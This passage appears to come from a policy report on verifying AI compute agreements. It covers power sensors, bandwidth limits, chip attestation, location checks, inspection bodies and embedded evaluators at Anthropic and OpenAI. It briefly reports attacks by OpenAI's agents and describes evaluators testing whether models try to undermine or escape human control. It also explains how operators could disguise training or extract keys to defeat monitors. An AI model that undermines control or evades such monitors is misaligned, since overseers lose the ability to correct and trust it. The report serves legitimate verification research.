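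Rahman and Tajdari relied on the chips' own readings of power, temperature and memory use. These readings need no extra sensors, but an operator could falsify them unless security features in the chip prevented it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to look for the once-a-second rhythm in the power draw of a whole data center.

| Study | Test conditions | Detection | Errors on honest work |
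|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads; 5-second recordings | 97% of undisguised recordings classified correctly; at least 99% detection for three unfamiliar disguises, 48–88% for a fourth | Included in the 3% misclassified |
| Kimpson | One H200; one small AI model; 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden training episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
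| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time; 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy overall; 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases | About 3% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center; 5-minute recordings | At least 96% of undisguised training; at least 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day | 1% per recording; about 0.1% per day-long run |

Undisguised training is evidently easy to recognize, but disguised training is harder, particularly when the classifier has not seen the disguise before. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest case to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights. They designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect new ones.

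Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In the simulated data center, the only effective disguise was to make the training steps extremely irregular. This did not slow the chips, but a small real training run needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. Even an imperfect monitor can therefore help with compute accounting, because an operator that needs twice as much computing for a hidden run has twice as much computing to conceal.

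If each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine evidence from many chips, or over longer periods, before investigating. The simulation reaches its 0.1 percent error rate by combining a whole day of recordings.

Kimpson's method also depends on an honest sample of the declared work. When he left idle time out of the sample, the alarm stayed on for almost all of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the problem. But when training contaminated the sample, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can test a monitor by running training they know about, but this does not expose every kind of contamination.

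The whole-building method is attractive because the operator never has to let anyone near the chips. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. However, the method detects a rhythm in the building's power draw, and some permitted work has a similar rhythm. If the treaty allowed small training runs, the rhythm alone would not show whether a run was above the limit. Equipment that smooths the power draw could also hide the signal, and operators may install it for the sake of the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to the chips' side of such equipment. They have not tested any of this on a real data center. They plan to try it on real training with an outside meter, but the hardware and setup are not yet available.

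A sensor that can recognize training may also reveal other information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the structure of AI models, and even to reconstruct users' text. Sensors that sample less often would probably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so inspectors may be able to recognize training without most of the detail.

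### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also try to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but a very slow link to everything else. The link could carry text for customers, but the much larger exchanges of data that training requires would take too long.

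A rough calculation shows why this might work. If each of the 128 chips produced 2,000 tokens per second, and each token took up 200 bytes with its packaging, the group would need to send about 410 megabits per second. If several groups tried to train a 100-billion-parameter model together, each group would have to share an update of about 200 gigabytes after every step. Sending that update over the same link would take 65 minutes, and a large training run needs many thousands of steps.

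This method reveals very little, because inspectors would need to examine the cables and the devices that enforce the limit, but not the models, code or data. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. But there seem to be no published experiments on this method, so the evidence for it is weaker than for recomputation or power sensors.

A group of chips with a slow link can still train a model by itself. At the rate assumed earlier, 128 chips could do about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days and would reach 10^24 in about seven and a half months. Smaller groups would take longer, but they might not run the largest models well. The bandwidth limit would also have to be looser for services that send images or video.

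The main technical threat to bandwidth limits is training that needs less communication. If engineers could shrink each update by a factor of 100, an update in the example would take 39 seconds instead of 65 minutes. Scher and Thiergart count advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate groups of chips, among the core difficulties for verification in general. Inspectors would also have to keep watching the building after installing the limits, because one unnoticed 100-gigabit cable would carry more than 240 times as much data as the slow link in the example.

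## Verification features built into AI chips

Taps, meters and bandwidth limits all work from outside the chip, so inspectors have to infer what it is doing and keep checking for cables that bypass their equipment. A chip could instead record its own work and sign the record. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other method. These features could also take the longest to arrive, because engineers have to design some of them into the silicon years before customers use the chip.

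### Signed records of a chip's work

The record would build on two security features that some AI chips already have. The first is secure boot. When the chip starts, a small program fixed in the silicon checks the digital signature on the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, and loads only versions that the manufacturer has signed. The second is confidential computing. Once the chip is running, this feature encrypts data so that the company running the data center cannot read it, and produces a signed statement of what software the chip has loaded.

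Each signature depends on a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that a statement came from that chip and has not been changed since. For verification, the firmware would also log traces of the chip's activity, such as a hash of each program and model it loaded. An inspector could then compare the log with the operator's declaration without seeing the models.

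Scher and Thiergart suggest another use, for a treaty under which countries test each other's models. The chip would run only code that both countries had approved, and neither country would see the other's secrets. A hash could confirm that the model being tested was the one its owner had deployed.

A log of programs does not fully show what the programs did, because an operator could disguise one job as another. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Even with reliable access to a chip's low-level software and memory, nobody yet has a dependable way to determine what code a job ran and where it stored the model and data if the operator tried to hide this.

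### When the attacker owns the chip

These features protect customers from hackers, but under a treaty the likely attacker is the government of the country where the chip is located. It can take chips to a laboratory, ruin a few hundred while learning how they work, and spend years on the problem. If it extracts a private key, it can sign false records that look genuine.

In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the data passing between a server's main processor and its memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from Intel processors and used them to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the main processor as well as the AI chip. Chipmakers generally do not intend these features to stop physical attacks of this kind. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips would withstand attacks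 by a well-resourced state.

Both governments would also have to trust whoever made the chip. Nvidia signs its own firmware, so Beijing might fear that Washington could order the company to sign a version that spied on Chinese users. Washington would have as little reason to believe records signed by a Chinese company's chip. Baker and colleagues want engineers to develop open-source designs for the security circuits, which both sides could study, and a way to scan finished chips to confirm that they match those designs. If a manufacturer had altered the master design, every chip would contain the change, and inspectors might find it by taking one apart. If it had altered only the chips for one data center, inspectors would need samples from there.

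A flaw in the silicon may also be impossible to fix with a software update. In that case, the owner would have to replace the chips, or inspectors would have to use external equipment instead.

### Location checks by signal delay

Inspectors looking for hidden data centers need to know where chips are, and a chip can help them without recording anything about its work. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and equipment along the route adds delay.

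A circle that wide can cover several countries, but using servers nearer the chip shrinks it. A 1-millisecond reply puts the chip within 150 kilometers of the server. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually identify the country, but not the building.

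An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, however good its connection.

Scher and Thiergart warn that extracting the chip's private key would get around this. The smuggler could load the key onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer quickly while the chip worked in Beijing. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each one. At a hypothetical $5,000 a chip, extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would cost $50 million. That might ruin a smuggling business, but a government that wanted a secret training run could easily afford it. The feature can therefore be adequate for export control without being adequate for a treaty.

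Missing replies are also a problem, because chips break, lose their connections and sit in warehouses. If 1 percent of a million chips are unresponsive at any time for such reasons, a state could hide several thousand among the 10,000 that inspectors expect not to hear from, so someone has to check in person. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, recommends supplementing timed signals with physical inspections. According to the report, this system should generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but the shortcomings of location checks have had too little attention.

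### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal puts a second processor beside the AI chip to check or limit its work. This design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is the security device on which Aarne and Petrie based their proposed agreements. The second processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory so that inspectors could see whether the contents matched the declared job. It could also control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, to keep groups of connected chips too small for a forbidden training run. A tamper-resistant enclosure around both processors would destroy the AI chip if someone tried to open the enclosure.

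If the guard is a separate processor, engineers can make it small and simple enough for both governments to examine, which would be very hard with a whole AI chip. They may also be able to add it to chips that companies already own. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it. The strongest versions, like the strongest taps between chips, would probably need redesigned hardware.

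"Flexible" means that the rules can change after the hardware is in place. Companies could therefore install the processor before a treaty exists, and governments could settle the limits later. But whoever can change the rules can also shut the chips down, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the United States and China both had to approve every update, neither could disable the other's data centers on its own. However, either could also block an urgent repair. Designers would need to separate routine security fixes from changes to the rules, and convince both sides that a security fix didn't also change the rules.

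The enclosure also makes repairs risky. Technicians regularly replace failed parts in servers, and a false alarm would destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Companies will want long trials before they accept this risk, which is another reason to start early. Scher and Thiergart list FlexHEGs and inference-only chips among the tools whose development must begin early.

### Design cycles and Nvidia's schedule

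How long it takes to add a verification feature depends on whether engineers put it in the silicon, the firmware, or the circuit board that holds the chip. Once a chipmaker has sent the design to the factory, changing the silicon means producing new masks, the patterns that the factory uses to print circuits, and repeating much of the testing. Engineers can change firmware at any time. Changing the circuit board takes longer than changing firmware but less time than changing the silicon.

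| Where the feature goes | Rough time to make the change | Can it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware or other software | One to two months for a simple change | Yes, if the existing circuits support it |
| Circuit board | A few months to add a small controller; longer for larger changes | Only if someone modifies the hardware |
| Silicon | More than two years | No |

These times cover getting a feature into a product. Finding out whether it can resist a determined government would take longer.

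Nvidia's main product in 2026 was the Blackwell generation, and it planned to release the next generation, Rubin, later that year and the one after that, Feynman, in 2028. A silicon change started in December 2026 would not be ready until at least 2029, so it would probably miss the first Feynman chips. Engineers might still be able to add a controller to the Feynman boards, and a firmware update could reach most Rubin chips. Because each generation stays in production for years, even a late board change could cover some of its chips.

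A small addition to the circuit board might help distinguish training from inference. A controller could hash the model weights that pass into the chip and count the distinct sets. The count would rise sharply during training, as the weights change, but stay low during inference, when the chip loads the same few models repeatedly. An operator would presumably try to disguise changing weights as other data, and the controller would have to detect this.

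Buyers then need time to start using new chips. About a year passed between the release of Blackwell and the first models trained on it. If Feynman follows the same pattern, developers will train their first models on it in 2029.

### The chips already in use

Chips without the new features will remain in data centers after chips with them go on sale. How much the older chips matter depends on how fast sales grow. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

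When sales grow steadily at this rate, the total computing power of all chips ever sold doubles every nine months too. Suppose every new chip is verifiable from some date and no old chips are retired. The older chips' share of all computing power t months after that date is 2^(−t/9), which is half after nine months and a quarter after eighteen. The last column below shows the result if chips providing a fifth of new computing power still lack the feature.

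| Months after the change | Share without the feature if every new chip has it | Share if four-fifths of new chips have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 50% | 60% |
| 18 | 25% | 40% |
| 27 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 36 | 6.3% | 25% |

The last column never falls below 20 percent, so a few chipmakers that held out would matter more in the long run than all the old chips. If sales grew more slowly, the old chips would keep their share for longer.

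The falling percentages are a little misleading, because the old chips lose none of their computing power. Suppose there are 10 million of them and a state hides 1 percent. At the rate of useful work in the earlier examples, 4 × 10^14 operations per second, those 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, three times the old American reporting threshold for training runs. They could do the same three years later. Governments would still have to retrofit the old chips with monitoring devices, track them or scrap them. Scrapping gets easier with time because the old chips become a small and inefficient part of the total, but inspectors would have to see the chips destroyed.

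Each nine months of delay in shipping chips with a verification feature would double the computing power left to retrofit, track or scrap. If work on a silicon feature began in December 2026 and the first chips shipped 27 months later, in March 2029, total computing power would have doubled three times in between. Seven-eighths of the existing computing power would have come from chips sold after work began, all without the feature. Even if every manufacturer switched at once in March 2029, the old chips' share of the total would not fall to a quarter until September 2030.

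### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

The first chip feature widely used for verification will probably be a location check to enforce American export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

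Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee later approved its own version 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act was likely to become law, but lawmakers had not released the final text as of December 4.

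The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this could mean signals that check a chip's location or periodic audits of the buyer's stock. The law would therefore not necessarily put anything new in a chip. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the final law keeps these deadlines, stronger mechanisms might not be required until about the end of 2030. If growth continues at the current rate, the world will have about 40 times as much AI computing power by then as in December 2026.

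In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account or put anything in writing.

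On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It estimates location from signal delays and data reported by the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By Nvidia's count, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than some data centers hold. The company gave no date for the new requirement. Nvidia had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling.

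Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence without waiting for a new generation of chips, so it is a useful sign of what existing chips can do. But Nvidia designed it, and the customer runs it. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by the Commerce Department operate the servers that time the signals.

### The H20 dispute

China has already objected to the idea of tracking features. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" (hidden ways to get into a system or control it) in the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown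 technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and that nobody could control them remotely.

In the following weeks, the press reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Fear of surveillance may not have been the main reason, because Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The dispute still shows how easily one government can describe another's proposal to locate chips as a plan to use them for spying or to switch them off. Nvidia's denial could not end the suspicion, just as a Chinese chipmaker's word would not be enough for Washington.

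### Export controls and a later treaty

Using chip features for export control first would give engineers practice against people who are trying to cheat, which they otherwise lack. They could learn from smugglers who try to fake locations and extract keys, as seismologists learned from Soviet tests. They would also find out how often chips in legitimate use fail to reply, and how many inspections are needed to follow up. A system that failed against smugglers would clearly be unfit for a treaty, but success against them would not be enough, because a state is a stronger opponent than a smuggling ring.

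Rehman notes that the March text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a list of the location and user of every advanced chip exported, and argues that the list should be compulsory because a treaty's inspectors could use it later. Old chips are hardest to deal with when nobody knows who has them, and a list started in 2027 would be a much better basis for retrofits than trying to reconstruct several years of sales during a crisis.

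These gains would come mostly outside China, however. The same defense bill is set to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Few chips with the new American features would legally reach China. Analysts would then have to calculate the share of computing power without the features separately for each country. In China, where American inspectors would need the features most, that share might hardly fall.

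Export controls could also make Chinese leaders less willing to accept such features later. When the three bills moved forward in July 2026, the Chinese embassy accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint was about supply chains and did not single out location checks. But a Chinese official who first encounters a technology as a way to deny China chips will probably be suspicious when an American negotiator proposes it as a neutral way to check that both sides are complying.

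How much damage this does depends on the design. A location check can work without a remote shutdown feature, and Chinese engineers could run their own timing servers instead of relying on an American company's results. If Nvidia published the method, those engineers could also look for hidden functions and test it on their own chips. A secret system whose servers and keys only Americans controlled might catch just as many smugglers, but Beijing would have good reason to reject it in a treaty. The independent operator that CSET recommends would be an improvement for American chipmakers and their customers, but it would not satisfy China while the Commerce Department alone decided who was independent.

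Export controls are therefore likely to help with the engineering and with tracking old chips, but also to reduce trust somewhat. Features that can limit or disable a chip would reduce trust much more, since they would confirm the fear behind the H20 complaint. Chinese chipmakers would also have to build comparable features into their own products, and no American export law can make them do so.

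## Inspection bodies and joint testing without a treaty

Verification tools need an organization that receives each government's declarations, compares them with what sensors and chips have recorded, and sends inspectors when the two don't match. Governments could set up much of this organization before they agree on any limits, and parts of it need no new technology.

### What could exist before a deal

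| Institution | Work before a deal | Work on the first day of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat | Draft procedures, hire core staff, keep records of equipment tests | Receive the first declarations and schedule visits |
| Inspectors | Practice in data centers whose owners volunteer | Visit declared sites and install equipment |
| Chip inventory and declaration format | Agree on what to count; list chips at home | Give both sides a starting total to check |
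| Whistleblower channel | Protect staff who report to their own government | Take reports of treaty violations from any member country |
| Interview procedures | Agree on who may attend; rehearse | Question the staff named in declarations |
| National intelligence | Look for large data centers abroad | Compare them with the declared sites |

The number of inspectors would depend on the rule. If they had to visit 200 sites four times a year, and each visit took four people one week on site and another week of preparation and writing, the work would take 6,400 weeks a year, or about 160 inspectors working 40 weeks each. The Institute for Progress estimates that fewer than a third as many people now work on technical AI verification worldwide. A stricter rule would require far more inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would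 ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so monitoring would have to cover many universities and ordinary companies.

Governments must also decide who controls the secretariat. The same proposal would start with an executive council of the United States and China and add other powerful countries later. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from earlier security agreements, suggests wider representation, with permanent seats or extra votes for the countries that lead in AI. A small secretariat that only drafted procedures could start work before governments settled this.

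The declaration format determines what inspectors can check. If one government reports the number of chips at each site and the other reports only electricity use, nobody can compare the two declarations. The format also needs a rule on whether to count chips that are in warehouses or rented to foreign companies.

A whistleblower channel works better when more people know about a violation. If 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If only 20 people know, it is about 18 percent. A government could keep the number of people who know low by giving more of the work to AI systems. These figures hold only if people decide independently, and a threat against employees' families could silence most of them at once.

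The Institute for Progress wants Congress to legislate on whistleblower protections at AI companies, which Congress could do without a treaty. Such protections might make American declarations somewhat more believable abroad. But a Chinese engineer who reported to a foreign body could be charged with spying unless a treaty made such reports lawful in China.

Inspectors could interview members of one team separately about what they trained and on which chips, then compare their answers with one another and with the chips' records. Governments could coach their staff, so inspectors would want to choose whom to interview at short notice and to see them alone. Rehearsing the procedure beforehand would make the two sides less likely to spend the first weeks of a treaty arguing over whether a security officer may sit in.

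Intelligence agencies can start first because they need nobody's consent. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to bring their specialists in Chinese technology together in a single organization, with access to all the relevant intercepted signals and reports from human sources. This organization would use satellite images, infrared sensing and chip supply records to find large foreign data centers and work out what they do. American agencies already track nuclear material in a similar way to support international inspectors.

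### Which nuclear inspection tools carry over

The usual model for an AI inspection body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Critics often reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because the technologies are so different. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the IAEA's tools would work for AI, without taking a side on whether to create such an agency.

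She listed 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programs. They belong to three streams of information: what governments report, what the agency collects itself (mostly through inspections), and other material such as news and scientific papers. For each tool, she looked for a counterpart in monitoring AI models and in monitoring compute. She then judged how complex the counterpart would be, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to set it up, and whether they could do so within a year.

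Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, the most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version searches for nuclear keywords and adds new items twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their assigned countries. An AI version could collect model announcements, patents, leaks and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

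She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Countries can tell the IAEA more than the rules require, and more often. AI companies already do something similar when they publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks. They could add summaries of their compute use or detailed safety test results, but this depends on their willingness.

The third tool is a full inventory. Nuclear facilities must list all their nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA uses these lists to calculate whether any is missing. An AI inventory would list the chips, servers and networking equipment in a data center, and the operator would submit it in confidence. Krawec rates the feasibility of an AI inventory as low for now because it would need a central body with the power to demand the lists.

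These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to set up, not how well it would catch cheating. Ranking them by the second measure might reverse the order. A state hiding a data center would not announce it or include it in voluntary reports, so the inventory is probably the most valuable of the three for a treaty.

The rating may also be too low, because a national government can begin an inventory alone. The Institute for Progress wants the Commerce Department's export control office to build a chip registry from American chipmakers' customer records.

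With a registry, inspectors could do the same kind of calculation that the IAEA does for nuclear material. Suppose a country starts the year with 2 million AI chips, acquires 900,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 100,000. It should then have 2.75 million. If inspectors can find only 2.72 million, 30,000 are missing. Those chips are only about 1 percent of the total, but at the rate of useful work in the earlier examples, they could perform more than 9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. They would reach 10^24, the limit for a single training run in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in about a day. Inspectors can count chips exactly because they have serial numbers, whereas measurements of nuclear material always contain some error.

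The comparison with the IAEA works less well for AI models than for chips. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but there is no equivalent way to measure what an AI system can do. An inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but someone judging whether an advanced model is dangerous may need to understand it about as well as its developers do.

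An inspection body also cannot force a government to comply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot enforce its findings alone. In Iran, inspectors could identify violations, but the consequences took decades. An AI treaty would probably need a much faster response, so governments would have to decide beforehand what they would do if inspectors reported a violation.

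### Equipment that both sides can trust

An inspection body also needs equipment that both governments trust. As with network taps and chips, one government fears that the equipment could be used for spying, and the other fears false reports of compliance. If one side built a device alone, only that side would fully know its weak points, and the other would suspect it of exploiting them.

As with the security circuits in chips, engineers from both countries could study a published design and examine randomly chosen finished devices to confirm that they match it. Suppose one side builds 20 monitors of the same design, and the other picks four at random to take apart before the remaining 16 go into use. If the builder has rigged five of the 20, the chance that the four include at least one rigged monitor is about 72 percent.

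A builder that rigged only one of the 20 monitors would have an 80 percent chance of keeping it out of the sample. But if the sides also drew lots for where each monitor went, the builder could not be sure the rigged one would end up where it wanted to cheat. If it rigged all 20, the other side's engineers would be certain to take a rigged one apart, but they would still have to recognize the change. Both sides would also have to guard the monitors between the draw and their installation.

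Joint attacks on the equipment would test it further. The Institute for Progress proposes an "adversarial grand challenge" in which teams from companies or national AI institutes would design verification systems, and judges would choose the best. Each team would get a small cluster of chips, run real AI work on it and make mock agreements with the other teams. A team could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

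This contest would show how the tools perform against people trying hard to beat them, and evidence of that kind is scarce. It would still be an easier test than a state would pose, because the teams would have less money and time than an intelligence agency. A team with government ties might also find a serious flaw and not report it if its government hoped to use it later. The Institute for Progress's examples of national institutes are American and British. A contest among allies could improve the equipment, but it would do little to convince Beijing that the equipment could be trusted.

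A standing group of experts, like the AI version of the Group of Scientific Experts that Daley wants, could do this work continuously. Its members could agree on a declaration format, publish the error rates of different monitors and run joint tests, without committing their governments to any limit. Krawec suggests starting a verification research program inside an existing organization, such as the Global Partnership on AI. That partnership belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and China is not a member. A new organization might therefore better serve Krawec's aim of bringing Americans and Chinese together, though it would take longer to set up.

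### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to AI inspection in 2026 was taking place inside American companies. Amodei's three-step plan for slowing AI development begins with embedding outside evaluators, which he calls the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testers cannot learn this from the model alone.

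On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace and can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

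A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | What they examine |
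|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks across the company, with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site staff for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |

In September, Sam Altman promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that it does not meet this promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers agreed it fell far short. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too much for Apollo to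 reach a firm conclusion. The public could learn this partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work. Inspectors under a treaty would need a similar right, since otherwise a government could restrict them and then cite their failure to find anything.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what deeper access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

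That range would be a problem for an agreement to limit the speed of AI progress. If the limit were 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below it, despite the company's cooperation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries more broadly that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Inspectors would at least have something easier to count if the rules covered chips and training runs.

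Outsiders also have to take much of METR's work on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence.

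If a company will not show this evidence to legislators in a friendly country, it is unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors. A treaty could use an intermediary that both governments trust to see the confidential evidence and report only a conclusion. METR does roughly this job for the public, but it is unclear whether China would accept any American organization in the role.

METR's independence is disputed even in the United States. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Amodei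 (2026) has since moved closer to the banking model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and a law could prevent a company from ending the arrangement.

Even then, the evaluators would differ from treaty inspectors. They study a company that has invited them in, mainly to assess whether its models and procedures are safe, and do not search for data centers it has hidden. They are learning how to work among trade secrets, question staff and agree on what to publish, experience that is most relevant to declared sites. Treaty inspectors could borrow those procedures, but would still need intelligence agencies and chip records to find undeclared sites.

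### The US-China dialogue

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the United States and China were discussing verification in their talks on AI. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and to open a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

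Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangement includes no verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI development. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lets rivals communicate and reduces the chance of accidental conflict. It could still give officials some practice, because using the incident channel well would require them to agree on what counts as an incident and what a report should contain, a small version of agreeing on a declaration format. Each government could also compare the other's reports with its own intelligence to learn how honest the other had been.

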